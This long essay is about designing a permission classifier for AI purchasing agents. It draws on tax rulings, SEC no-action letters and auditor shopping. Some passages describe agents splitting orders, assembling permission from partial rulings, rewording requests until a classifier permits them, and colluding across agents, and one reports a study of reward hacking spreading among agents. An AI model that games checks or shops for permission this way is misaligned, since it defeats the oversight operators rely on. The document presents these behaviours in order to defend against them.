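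The operator should let ordinary code decide when to reuse a ruling. The code returns a stored ruling only if every fact the ruling depended on matches, the rule has not changed and the ruling has not expired. Otherwise the classifier judges the request in a fresh session, without seeing earlier rulings. The code then compares the new ruling with those in the most similar past cases. If they differ, the classifier has to name the fact that explains the difference, and if it can't, the request goes to the finance department.

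Reuse also spreads mistakes, because a wrong permission that the classifier might have given once in ten tries goes to every matching agent after the system stores it. The finance department should review each ruling before the system stores it. The system should also record which agents relied on each ruling, so that the operator can tell them if the department reverses it.

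## Giving a narrower ruling instead of none

A purchase can raise several questions, and the classifier may be able to settle some of them even when it can't rule on the whole request. A partial ruling answers one issue or step and expresses no opinion on the rest. The IRS introduced such rulings, dropped them, and brought them back in May 2026.

### Six policies in 25 years

These rulings concern corporate restructurings such as mergers and spin-offs. In a spin-off, a company distributes a subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders.

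| Year | What the IRS would rule on |
|---|---|
| 2001 | The whole transaction, but for most restructurings only if it raised a significant issue |
| 2009 | For spin-offs, a single issue or step, on a trial basis |
| 2013 | Significant issues only |
| 2017 | For spin-offs, a significant issue or, on a trial basis, the whole transaction |
| 2024 | The whole transaction only |
| 2026 | Either |

In 2001, a company whose deal raised one significant issue could get an IRS ruling on the whole deal. From 2013, the IRS ruled only on the significant issue, not on whether the whole deal qualified for its intended tax treatment. Companies planning a spin-off later regained a choice between the two kinds of ruling, but companies planning other restructurings could get only the narrower kind until 2024 (EY, 2026).

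Taxpayers and their advisers had complained to the IRS that rulings took too long and had to cover too much, and they asked it to bring back narrow rulings. The IRS agreed, to use its resources more efficiently and to make rulings quicker and easier to get. Its announcement gives no figures on processing times and no reason for the 2024 decision, so the history is weak evidence for either policy. A classifier's operator can get better evidence by trying both policies on the same past requests and comparing the errors and the review time.

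### How the 2026 programme works

A company can now ask the IRS about one legal question within a restructuring if the question is "significant" and belongs solely to the IRS office for corporate matters. A significant question must be germane, meaning the IRS has to resolve it to determine some element of the deal's tax treatment, and specific, meaning the company has stated it as narrowly as possible. Questions with an obvious answer don't qualify.

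In the shelving example, "Does this order need approval?" is germane but not specific. "Do delivery charges count towards the $10,000 limit?" is both.

The company still has to describe the whole deal, cite the closest legal authorities and explain why they don't resolve the issue. If the issue is one requirement of a tax provision, the company must also represent that the deal meets the other requirements. If the issue concerns one part of a larger deal, the company must represent what the tax consequences of the larger deal will be, assuming it gets the ruling it wants.

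The IRS then states in the letter that "no opinion is expressed" on the overall tax consequences, or on any issue or step that the letter doesn't specifically address. It also reserves the right to rule, even adversely, on any other issue in the deal. This makes it risky for a company to ask only about one favourable point in a doubtful deal.

A classifier's operator should reserve the same right. If an agent asks only whether a supplier is on the approved list, but its request shows that it has split a $12,000 purchase, the classifier should rule "forbidden".

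### Ruling around an excluded issue

When a deal depends on a question from the no-ruling list, the IRS may rule on the rest using the taxpayer's stated view of that question, unless the question matters too much to the result. The IRS then states in the ruling that it did not consider the excluded question and expresses no opinion on it.

A classifier can cover both possibilities instead of adopting the agent's view. For the shelving order, it could reply, "If delivery charges don't count, the order needs no approval. If they do, the order comes to $10,200 and needs approval." The agent then gains nothing by claiming the more convenient answer, and the finance department can settle the matter by answering yes or no. This works for one or two open questions, but three already produce eight combinations.

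The information letters described earlier are narrower still, and the IRS warns that they are no substitute for a ruling. If the classifier replies with only a principle, such as "Approval for one order does not carry over to the next", an agent could apply it to its own case and cite the classifier as its authority. The operator should therefore mark these replies as general information in a field that the ordering system can read.

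### The purchasing request in parts

Suppose the purchasing agent bought $6,000 of pumps last week, half expecting to need more. It now wants to place a second $6,000 order with the same supplier, for pumps that come with control software. The classifier can't rule on the whole order, but it could send this reply:

| Issue | Response |
|---|---|
| Is the supplier on the approved list? | Yes |
| Does the project's budget cover the pumps? | Yes, if the project manager asked for them |
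| Do the two orders count as one? | No ruling. The question is under study until 1 March 2027, and the purchasing manager decides meanwhile |
| Does the software need security approval? | No opinion. The IT department decides |
| May the agent place the order? | No opinion |

The narrower ruling identifies the two remaining questions and whom the agent can ask. The purchasing manager only has to answer one question rather than review the whole file.

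The classifier answers single issues with "yes" instead of "permitted", which an agent might take as permission for the whole order. The operator should reserve "permitted" for complete acts. "Forbidden" doesn't need this restriction, because one broken rule is enough to forbid an order. If the company has banned the supplier, the classifier should rule "forbidden" on the whole order, whatever the answers to the other questions.

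### Shortlists of possible answers

Machine learning has three other ways to give a partial answer instead of none. One is a prediction set, a shortlist that contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

Suppose an order needs one of four levels of approval: none, project manager, finance manager or finance director. The operator takes 99 past orders and, for each one, counts how many levels separate the classifier's answer from the right one. The operator then finds the 90th smallest gap. If that gap is one level, the classifier lists its own answer and the levels next to it. On new orders of the same kind, the list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. If the list contains only "finance manager" and "finance director", the agent still knows that it may not go ahead alone. If the only possible answers were "permitted" and "forbidden", a list containing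 both would be an abstention.

A shortlist can meet its guarantee and still exclude almost no options. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models score summaries from 1 to 5 and built sets of scores designed to contain the human score at least 90% of the time. The sets met that target on every criterion. On average, they contained about three of the five possible scores for relevance, but about 4.9 for fluency and for factual consistency.

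Gupta and Kumar suggest sending a case to a person when its set covers the whole scale. Across all their data, wider sets went with larger errors, with a correlation of 0.58. Within single criteria it was at most 0.34, and for relevance it was about zero. This is probably because their method gives every case on a criterion the same margin, so a set gets narrower only near the ends of the scale. An operator that wants to pick out difficult requests needs a margin that varies with the request.

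A shortlist can also be a step towards a single answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, had models pick the response that people preferred from 5, 10 or 20 candidates. With more candidates, a model's confidence became a worse guide to whether people agreed with it. Their solution is to draw up a shortlist, then choose from it or abstain. If the shortlist contains the right answer 90% of the time and the choice from it is right 95% of the time, the guarantee for the final answer is

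0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is no less reliable in the cases where the model is confident enough to choose.

### Less detailed answers

A model that is unsure of a detail can leave it out. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), a model splits its answer into separate claims and rates its confidence in each. It replaces a doubtful claim with vaguer versions until one passes a confidence threshold, and drops the claim if none does. Across five models and two sets of questions, this balanced errors against retained information better than deleting doubtful claims did, by up to 35.61% on the study's measure.

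Models can also learn to do this in a single step. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked each model the same question 20 times and looked for the most detailed answer that at least 16 responses supported. If the responses gave different birth dates for Einstein but agreed on 1879, the model learned to answer "1879". If they agreed on nothing, it learned to say it didn't know.

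After training, all four models gave more correct answers on kinds of question left out of the training. Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct answers rose from 20% to 53%, counting less detailed answers as correct. But the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, did worse than before on a comparison that ranks an abstention above a wrong answer. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where its original response was better, the trained model had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. An operator that trains a classifier this way should check that it still abstains when it should.

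For permissions, a vaguer answer can be riskier than a detailed one. "Born in 1879" follows from "born on 14 March 1879", so it is at least as likely to be true. But "the agent may buy from this supplier" does not follow from "the agent may buy these pumps from this supplier", and it permits much more. When a detailed answer is too uncertain to give, the classifier should replace it only with a statement that it implies. If its best answer is that an order needs the finance director's approval, but it is unsure how senior the approver must be, it can safely rule that the order needs somebody's approval.

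### Leaving some answers blank

The closest counterpart to a partial ruling is a classifier that assigns several labels to one item and may leave some of them blank. Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Reliable Multilabel Classification*, worked out when it should. If each wrong label costs 1 and each blank costs *c*, the classifier should leave a label blank when

min(*p*, 1 − *p*) > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the label applies. With *c* at 0.05, it answers only when it is at least 95% sure. This is Chow's rule applied to one label at a time.

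The formula assumes that the harms from separate errors add up. If one wrong label spoils the whole result, the classifier also needs the probability that all the labels are correct together. This is the case for purchases, because an order is permitted only if it satisfies every rule.

Companies already process documents field by field. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) tests a system that decides which fields of an invoice to trust and which to send to a person. It uses one prompt to find a single field and another to list everything in the document. The first tends to produce made-up values for missing fields and the second tends to miss inconspicuous ones, so a value found with both is more believable.

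In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the text of 800 receipts and got 49% of them right. With a target error rate of 10%, the best practical method accepted 31.8% of the fields, and an average of 9.6% of those were wrong. But the error rate exceeded the target in 47.5% of the random data splits.

Errors cluster because a receipt that is hard to read produces several wrong fields. Gurram estimates that this clustering roughly halves the effective sample size. Under a strict guarantee that treated each receipt as a single unit, only 6% of the fields were accepted. An operator that needs 300 checked rulings to establish an error rate therefore can't get them by splitting 100 requests into three issues each.

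### Assembling a permission that nobody gave

Suppose an order raises three issues, and the classifier is 95% sure of a favourable answer on each. If its errors are independent, the chance that all three answers are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

Each answer meets the 95% threshold for ruling "permitted" implied by the earlier losses, but the order as a whole does not. Permitting it has an expected loss of about 14% × 20, or 2.9, compared with 1 for escalation. An agent that asked about the whole order would therefore have to wait for a person, but one that asks three separate questions gets three favourable answers and can treat them as permission for the whole order, which the classifier would not have given.

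| Issues | Chance that all answers are right, at 95% each | Confidence needed on each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 86% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 77% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% |

The errors may not be independent. If they always occurred together, three answers that are each 95% likely to be right would all be right 95% of the time. If they never overlapped, all three would be right 85% of the time, so the figure for independent errors is close to the worst case. If a classifier's errors cluster as Gurram's did, the true figure will be somewhat higher, but the operator has to measure it before relying on it.

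Answers that are each correct can together permit something the rules forbid. An agent may ask on Monday whether it can place a $6,000 order, and on Friday whether it can place another. Each order is below the limit, so "yes" is correct both times if the classifier considers each order by itself. But the rule against splitting a purchase applies only when the two orders are considered together.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a similar problem when several language models each handled part of a question. In one example, four models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest American AI start-up flotation of 2026. Exactly one sector could win, so the chances should have added up to 100%, but they came to 250%. In the main tests, between 33% and 94% of the combined answers were inconsistent. Neither telling the models how the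 questions fitted together nor having another model combine the answers solved the problem. Ordinary code that was given the constraints could adjust the numbers until they were consistent.

Kotawala also proves that answers that are each consistent on their own are guaranteed to be consistent together only if no constraint links the questions. An operator can use this to decide how to divide a request. The approved supplier list and the project's budget are separate rules, so the classifier can consider them one at a time. It should consider the sizes of the two orders together because the $10,000 limit can apply to their total.

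### Keeping the whole order in view

The risk of assembly probably explains why the IRS ordinarily refuses to rule on only part of an integrated transaction, which is roughly a set of steps that form a single deal. The IRS doesn't state its reason, but another of its rules is consistent with that explanation. It ordinarily won't rule on a change in accounting method for only one of two interrelated items in a company's accounts. The 2026 programme relaxes the general policy for certain restructurings, but the IRS still requires a description of the whole deal.

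A disclaimer gives less protection with agents than with taxpayers. A company's lawyers will read the "no opinion" clause, but an agent that summarises its notes may keep "supplier approved" and lose the rest. The ordering system should therefore enforce the limits of a partial ruling:

- The classifier draws up the list of issues from the company's rules, so that an agent can't leave out an awkward one.
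- The system files every partial ruling under the purchase request and places the order only when each issue has an answer.
- Before the order goes out, code adds up related orders and checks that the combined confidence meets the bar for the whole order.

If the combined confidence is too low, a person has to review the whole order. The purchasing manager's decision that the two orders are separate wouldn't be enough, because it leaves the classifier's other answers unchecked.

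The operator should also measure errors per order, not per issue. Suppose 200 orders go out based on partial rulings on three issues each, and the finance department later judges that it would have allowed 176 of them. The error rate is 12%, although the classifier may have been wrong on only about 4% of the separate issues. The operator should publish the 12% as selective risk. Coverage should include only requests that received an answer on every issue. Otherwise, the operator could raise it by answering just the easy part of each request.

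## Deciding what an agent may do after a non-ruling

Suppose the purchasing agent asks whether it may place its second order of pumps and receives "No opinion". It knows who will settle the open questions, but not whether it may order in the meantime. One agent might reason that nobody has forbidden the order, and another that nobody has permitted it. Both are right, because a non-ruling neither permits nor forbids the order. What an agent may do after a non-ruling depends on a default rule, and if the operator doesn't write one, each agent will make up its own.

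### Four defaults

| Default | Effect of a non-ruling | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Act at your own risk | The applicant may go ahead, and the authority may object later | American tax rulings |
| Deemed approval | Silence counts as permission once a deadline passes | EU merger control |
| Deemed refusal | Silence counts as a refusal once a deadline passes | Appeals over access to EU documents |
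| Wait for a human | Nothing happens until a person decides | Claude Code after repeated blocks |

A taxpayer who can't get a ruling may still go ahead with the transaction and file a return. If the tax authority later disagrees, the taxpayer pays the tax with interest. Letting the taxpayer proceed works because money can repair most of the harm, and the person who took the risk pays.

Deemed approval needs more safeguards. Under Article 10(6) of the EU Merger Regulation, a merger counts as approved if the European Commission misses its deadline, normally 25 working days for a first review and 90 for an in-depth one. But the companies generally can't complete the merger before then, the review period starts only when their file is complete, and it can be suspended if they withhold information. An operator that copied the deadline without these safeguards would reward an agent for leaving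 out a fact and waiting.

Deemed refusal gives the applicant something to challenge, even if it sounds harsh. If an EU institution doesn't answer an appeal over access to a document in time, the applicant can treat the silence as a refusal and challenge it in court. Under "wait for a human", an applicant whose request is still in a queue has no decision to appeal.

### A season without answers

The best-documented recent case of an authority going silent comes from American company law. Under Rule 14a-8, a shareholder in a listed company can have a proposal included in the papers the company sends out before its annual meeting, so that all shareholders can vote on it. The company may exclude a proposal on certain grounds, for instance that it concerns ordinary business or that the shareholder didn't prove ownership of the shares. For decades, companies that wanted to exclude a proposal first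 asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, to agree. The law never required them to ask, but companies and shareholders generally accepted the staff's answer.

On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering nearly all of these requests for the season ending in September 2026. The SEC (2025) cited the guidance already available and the staff's workload after a long government shutdown. Companies still had to give notice of an exclusion at least 80 days before filing their final papers.

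If a company stated without qualification that it had a "reasonable basis" for excluding a proposal, the staff would reply that, based solely on that statement, they would not object. This reply was a substitute for a ruling, and the staff would not check whether the basis was sound. About 95% of notices included the statement, according to Gerber and Gim (2026), in *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season*.

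*Your Vote, Their Permission* (Wilson, 2026) describes an example from a lawsuit against the SEC. On 12 January the shareholder group As You Sow learned that Royal Gold meant to exclude its proposal. The next day it told the SEC that it would respond. Two days later, before any response had arrived, the SEC staff sent Royal Gold a letter saying they did not object, a non-ruling that looked very much like permission.

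### What the companies did

The staff had turned down 89 requests in the 2025 season and would now turn down almost none, so some investors feared that companies would exclude most proposals. The companies were more careful than that. One count comes from Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) and another from Morrison (2026), in *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review*. They differ in method but show the same pattern:

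| Count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests or notices (Gibson Dunn) | 378 | 179 |
| Proposals excluded (Gibson Dunn) | 201 | 166 |
| Share of all proposals excluded (Gibson Dunn) | 25% | 26% |
| Requests or notices (Morrison) | 355 | 227 |
| Proposals excluded (Morrison) | 192 | 174 |
| Share of all proposals excluded (Morrison) | 22% | 24% |

Gibson Dunn counted 199 fewer attempts by companies to exclude proposals, but only 35 fewer exclusions. In 2025 the staff rejected 31% of the requests they answered. In 2026 companies seem to have done some of that filtering themselves by not attempting the weaker cases.

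Gerber and Gim, lawyers who advise companies, explain why a company might include a shareholder's proposal rather than exclude it. A shareholder whose proposal is excluded might sue, bring several proposals by another route, or campaign against the directors. Many proposals were going to lose the vote anyway, so including them did little harm.

Six shareholders sued. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following The SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counts fewer than 30 such lawsuits in the previous 50 years. PepsiCo settled the day after it was sued and AT&T settled after nine days, both by agreeing to hold the vote. Axon agreed to disclose its political spending for five years.

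Judges decided the other three cases, all on the "ordinary business" ground. UnitedHealth and the insurer Chubb kept the proposals out. Mondaq's *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores The Need For Shareholder Proposal Reform* reports that the proposal to Chubb concerned whether to pursue those responsible for climate-related losses, which the court placed at "the very core" of an insurer's business. But another judge ordered BJ's Wholesale Club to include a pension fund's proposal on deforestation, which the fund later withdrew. Four of the six challengers therefore won something, and a staff letter didn't protect a company from being sued.

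### Other explanations for the numbers

Other things changed too, so we can't conclude that silence makes people careful. Shareholders submitted 20% fewer proposals. Chris Mueller, who had attracted 44 exclusion notices in 2025, submitted no proposals in 2026, according to *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff, 2026).

The comparison year was also unusual. In February 2025 the staff had withdrawn guidance that favoured shareholders (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026, *The 2026 Proxy Season*). Companies then tried to exclude 47% of proposals, compared with 29% in 2024 and 28% in 2026. Although attempts fell back to their earlier level, Gibson Dunn's figures imply that exclusions rose from about 15% of proposals in 2024 to 26% in 2026. Most of that rise came before the staff went silent, so the silence can't have caused most of it, though it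 may have helped to sustain it.

The totals also don't show who was affected. Holt and colleagues found that the share of notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half, while the share aimed at one individual, John Chevedden, nearly doubled. This is partly because Chevedden files a great many proposals, but companies still appear to have treated silence as permission mainly when the person who filed the proposal was unlikely to sue.

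In August 2026 the staff stopped sending even the "no objection" letters until further notice, under terms set out in the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). The SEC's chairman had remarked that none of the "dire predictions" about the season came true, according to Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*. His remark is fair if judged only by the totals. In September the commission proposed abolishing the rule.

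Operators should take the season as a warning about relying on "act at your own risk" as a default. It restrained companies because others could hold them accountable. A purchasing agent faces no such deterrent, and the people it harms may never learn that it acted without a ruling. An operator should also never send an automatic "no objection" based on the agent's own claim to have good reasons.

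### Failing the task

Microsoft has proposed a much stricter default for its own models. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, a model must fail a task if completing it would break a rule in the code (Digital Trends, *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*). The model must also count any violation as a failure, so it can't claim success by working around a rule.

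This is a good rule for an agent that has received a ruling of "forbidden". It doesn't settle what to do after a non-ruling, because nobody has yet determined whether the act would break a rule. An agent could follow the code and still place the order because it thinks that doing so probably wouldn't break a rule.

The missing default could go in the policies of the business that deploys the model, which the draft ranks above the preferences of individual users. If the company's policy is not to place an order without a ruling, an employee can't override it by telling the agent to buy the pumps anyway. The company should also avoid counting a task that an agent stopped after a non-ruling as an ordinary failure, since that would give agents a reason to go ahead.

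### How one agent's reading could spread

An agent that goes ahead after a non-ruling sets an example for other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how strongly such examples influence others. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish the task. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

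When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but in teams 94% cheated after seeing in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been marked "accepted". The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

The unlabelled cheats are closer to a non-ruling, since nobody had approved or rejected them. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that cheated in every round. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

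Vaid also told some lone agents that a submission was labelled accepted when it passed the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 out of 68 cheated, although they had seen no cheating. In teams that had an empty record and weren't told how submissions were labelled, four out of 68 agents cheated. The statement only described how the check worked, but many agents acted as if it had changed the rule. An agent that discovers the ordering system accepts orders after a non-ruling might draw the same conclusion.

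These experiments don't measure how one interpretation of a non-ruling would spread among agents. The rule in the experiments was clear, whereas a non-ruling leaves the rule open, which probably makes copying easier. On the other hand, the cheating also showed agents a method that worked, while an agent already knows how to place an order. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

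The results on warnings are easier to apply. When a cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent warned them in the team chat. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated after the same warning. Rejection also came too late for many agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats cheated too.

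The operator should therefore publish the default before agents start receiving non-rulings. The ordering system should mark any order placed without a ruling as "not reviewed" and hide it from other agents until a person has decided on it. Agents can't copy an order they haven't seen, though Vaid did not test whether hiding a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

### Matching the default to the act

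The losses in Chow's rule help to choose a default for each act, since no single default suits them all. *A* is again the loss from carrying out a forbidden act, but it now counts only what remains after undoing what can be undone. *B* is again the loss from dropping a permitted act. Escalating has a loss of 1 for the review plus *w* for the wait. If the act has a probability *p* of being permitted, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *A* for acting, *p* × *B* for refusing and 1 + *w* for waiting for review.

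Take the second order of pumps, and suppose there is an even chance that the company would permit it:

| Situation | *A* | *B* | *w* | Act | Refuse | Wait | Best default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pumps with free returns | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Act |
| Made-to-order pumps | 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 1.5 | Wait |
| Made-to-order pumps for a project that is standing idle | 20 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 5 | Refuse, and rent pumps instead |
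| Replacement pump during a flood | 20 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 31 | Act, and report at once |

Acting carries little risk when returns are free, but an order for a made-to-order pump is hard to undo, so it is worth a short wait. The flood shows why an operator shouldn't make every agent wait after every non-ruling, because refusing and waiting have consequences too and can be the most dangerous choices in an emergency.

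Deemed approval combines waiting with acting. Suppose the purchasing manager answers 80% of requests by the deadline and the rest go through unexamined. For the made-to-order pumps, the expected cost is

0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.3

That is more than twice the loss from waiting for the manager. With free returns the loss is 1.5, which is no better than waiting and worse than acting at once. Deemed approval is useful only where a mistake does little harm and a request might otherwise wait forever. Even then, agents must not be able to delay the reviewer, for example by flooding the queue.

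The table covers only the company's losses, not harm to other people. Suppose a supplier offers a discount in return for customers' addresses, and the classifier can't tell whether the privacy policy allows it. The company might lose very little by going ahead, but the customers can't take their addresses back, and most would never find out. In a case like this, the agent should wait for a person to decide, even if the table favours acting, unless the delay would hurt those same people more, as it might in a flood.

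When an agent acts without a ruling, its owner bears the risk, so the owner should agree to this in advance and set a limit, such as $2,000 of unreviewed orders a month.

Whoever owns a rule should set these defaults by type of act and publish them. If the classifier picked a default for each request, an agent could read a default of "act" as a hint that the answer was nearly "permitted". When one order leaves several issues open, the strictest of their defaults should apply. For example, even if the pumps can be returned for free, returning them doesn't undo a connection their control software has already made to the company's network.

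Any default also invites manipulation. Agents allowed to act after a non-ruling have a reason to reword weak requests until the classifier declines to rule, while agents barred from acting will be tempted to ask again.

### Wording that can't pass for permission

The "no objection" letters show how easily a non-ruling can turn into a permission. The staff wrote that their lack of objection was "based solely on" the company's own statement. If someone leaves out that condition, all that remains is that the regulator doesn't object. An agent could make the same omission when it summarises its notes.

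Each sentence of a non-ruling should therefore be safe to quote alone. "We found no rule against this order" fails that test, and so does "This order is outside the classifier's scope", which an agent might take to mean that no rule applies. Even "Do not place this order unless the purchasing manager approves it" contains the words "the purchasing manager approves it". A safer message for the made-to-order pumps would be:

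> The classifier has not decided whether the order in purchase request 4471 is permitted. Do not place this order. Only the purchasing manager can release it, and a decision is due by 11 December 2026. If no decision arrives by then, the order stays on hold and the request goes to the finance director.

The last sentence prevents the deadline from becoming a deemed approval.

The standard pumps need a different message, because there the default lets the agent act:

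> The classifier has not decided whether purchase request 4472 is permitted. Purchasing rule 12 applies to orders that the supplier will take back free of charge. An agent that uses rule 12 must cite it and not the classifier.

Here the permission comes from a company rule, and anyone can look up the rule and its conditions. If the pumps turn out not to be returnable, the agent can't blame the classifier.

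The operator can test a non-ruling message by splitting it into sentences and giving each one to several language models, along with the agent's request. If any model concludes that the classifier has permitted the requested action, the sentence needs rewriting. The operator can also have agents summarise their notes after a long task, then check whether the summaries still include "no ruling".

Some agents will still misquote the message, so the ordering system should ignore what they write about it. It should release an order only if the company's own records contain a ruling of "permitted", a manager's approval or a published default that covers the order.

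## Stopping agents from asking again until they get the answer they want

If the ordering system releases an order whenever the records contain a "permitted" ruling, an agent that received "forbidden" or a non-ruling has a reason to reword its request and try again. If the classifier's answers vary even a little with the wording, the agent may eventually get a "permitted" ruling this way without lying or finding a loophole.

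### What twenty tries are worth

Suppose the rules forbid an order, but each new wording has a 5% chance of getting "permitted", independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* wordings succeeds is

1 − 0.95^*n*

With 20 wordings that is 64%, and 14 already give the agent slightly better than even odds.

The error rate per request doesn't show how often agents get permission by asking again. Suppose the classifier has a 5% chance of wrongly permitting each request, and 100 agents each keep rewording a forbidden order until they get permission or have tried 20 times. About 64 of them succeed, but together they make about 1,280 requests, so the error rate is still only 5%. The operator should also count how many forbidden purchases ever received permission.

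Making the classifier more consistent delays these agents only briefly. At an error rate of 0.5% per wording, an agent that tries 20 wordings gets the answer it wants about 10% of the time, and one that tries 200 gets it 63% of the time. A language model can write 200 versions of a request in minutes.

The 5% is an assumption, and an operator can replace it with the rate from the paraphrase test described earlier. Some sensitivity to wording is normal. *JudgeSense* (2026), which covers 25 language models acting as judges, found that rewording a prompt almost always reduced agreement more than repeating it did.

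### Correlated tries and cooperating agents

Different wordings of one request are rarely independent, because a classifier that firmly forbids an order in one form will usually forbid it in others. An average of 5% can arise in very different ways:

| How the 5% arises | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every forbidden order gets through on 5% of wordings | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
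| One order in five gets through on 25% of wordings, the rest never | 5% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| One order in 20 gets through on every wording, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The middle row is probably closest to real classifiers. In that row, an agent with a single forbidden order will usually fail, no matter how often it asks. But an agent with 100 such orders would get 20 through instead of five and learn which kinds are worth trying.

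Agents can get around a limit on tries per agent by cooperating. Twenty agents that each ask once have the same 64% chance of getting the answer they want as one agent that asks 20 times. If the operator allows three tries per agent, ten agents still have 30 tries and a 79% chance. They may do better than a single agent with 30 tries, because different models phrase things differently and their tries are less correlated. Once one succeeds, the others can copy its wording.

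### How the IRS handles repeated requests

A taxpayer who asks the IRS for a letter ruling must state whether the taxpayer, a related party or a predecessor has asked about the same or a similar issue before, even if no ruling followed. The taxpayer must also disclose similar pending requests and any preliminary meeting, with the dates of each and how the IRS handled it. If a related company files a similar request before the ruling arrives, the taxpayer must report that too.

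The duty to disclose covers similar issues and related companies, so a corporate group can't escape it by rephrasing the question or having a subsidiary ask. The duty still depends on honesty, because the taxpayer only has to disclose what it and its representatives know.

The IRS also makes it hard for taxpayers to seek a better answer from a second office. The office that issues rulings ordinarily won't take up an issue that an examiner is already considering in one of the taxpayer's earlier returns. Local directors can also issue written answers, but they won't if the taxpayer has sent a similar question to the ruling office.

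A taxpayer who learns that the ruling will be adverse has ten days to withdraw the request. After a withdrawal, the office keeps the papers and generally notifies the officials who examine the taxpayer's returns, and it may add its own views on the issue. It generally doesn't notify them if the office had not yet formed an adverse opinion, or if the taxpayer states in writing that it has abandoned the deal.

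### Does withdrawal invite shopping?

By itself, the option to withdraw encourages repeated requests, because a taxpayer can learn the answer without receiving an adverse ruling and so risks less by trying an aggressive position. The notice to examiners removes most of that advantage. The taxpayer also has to disclose the withdrawn request if it asks again, and it usually loses the fee. Under these rules, a taxpayer gains little from withdrawing except time to change the plan.

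They still have gaps. A taxpayer can abandon one deal and later carry out a similar one without asking, which avoids both the notice and the disclosure. It can also withdraw as soon as the early conversations go badly, before the office has formed an opinion.

A more serious weakness is that the notice may discourage asking more than it discourages acting. The IRS audits so few returns that an aggressive taxpayer who never asks will probably escape attention, while one who asks and then withdraws the request has pointed the examiner to the issue. A company can avoid this by having its ordering system hold any order an agent never asked about.

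A classifier that answers in seconds has no ten-day window for withdrawing a request, but an agent can still withdraw one after the classifier asks a question. Suppose the classifier asks the purchasing agent whether it expected the second order when it placed the first. Instead of answering, the agent drops the request and files a new one, saying that the second need was unexpected. The operator should keep a record of the dropped request and the unanswered question, and require someone other than the agent to confirm the new statement.

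European customs law goes further by making an unwelcome answer binding. An importer can ask a customs authority to decide a product's tariff category, either where the importer is established or where it plans to trade. According to the European Commission's *European Binding Tariff Information (EBTI)*, the decision generally lasts three years and binds the importer and every customs authority in the EU. The importer must declare the decision when it brings in the goods, so it can't ignore an answer it dislikes and try another country. The Commission also publishes the decisions in a database and gives authorities guidance on preventing importers from shopping for a better answer. A classifier's "forbidden" ruling should likewise apply to the purchase, whichever agent asks next.

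### Shopping for auditors and credit ratings

Companies can also look for a more lenient auditor instead of asking the same one again. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes research on about 3,560 financially distressed American companies. Auditors issue a going-concern warning when they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business. The researchers estimated whether each company was more likely to avoid a warning by keeping its auditor or by switching, and counted it as an opinion shopper if it chose the option more likely to avoid one.

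By that measure, 57% of the companies shopped, and 16% of the shoppers received a warning, compared with 28% of the others. This gap is weak evidence, because the researchers defined shoppers as companies whose choice improved their odds of avoiding a warning. The bankruptcy figures are stronger evidence, because among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion, compared with 19% of the rest. Shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, just after the United States created a national audit regulator, and then returned to its earlier level.

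PCAOB staff report a related pattern in *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025). Just under 30% of major corrections to published accounts followed a change of auditor in the previous year, although only about 11% of companies change auditor in an average year. This may be because troubled companies are more likely to do both. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Auditors Who Allow Them to Opportunistically Report* offers better evidence of a motive. After dismissing an auditor, companies made more and larger changes to their estimates that raised reported income, but not more or larger changes that lowered it. Strong corporate governance and a high-quality new auditor limited the effect.

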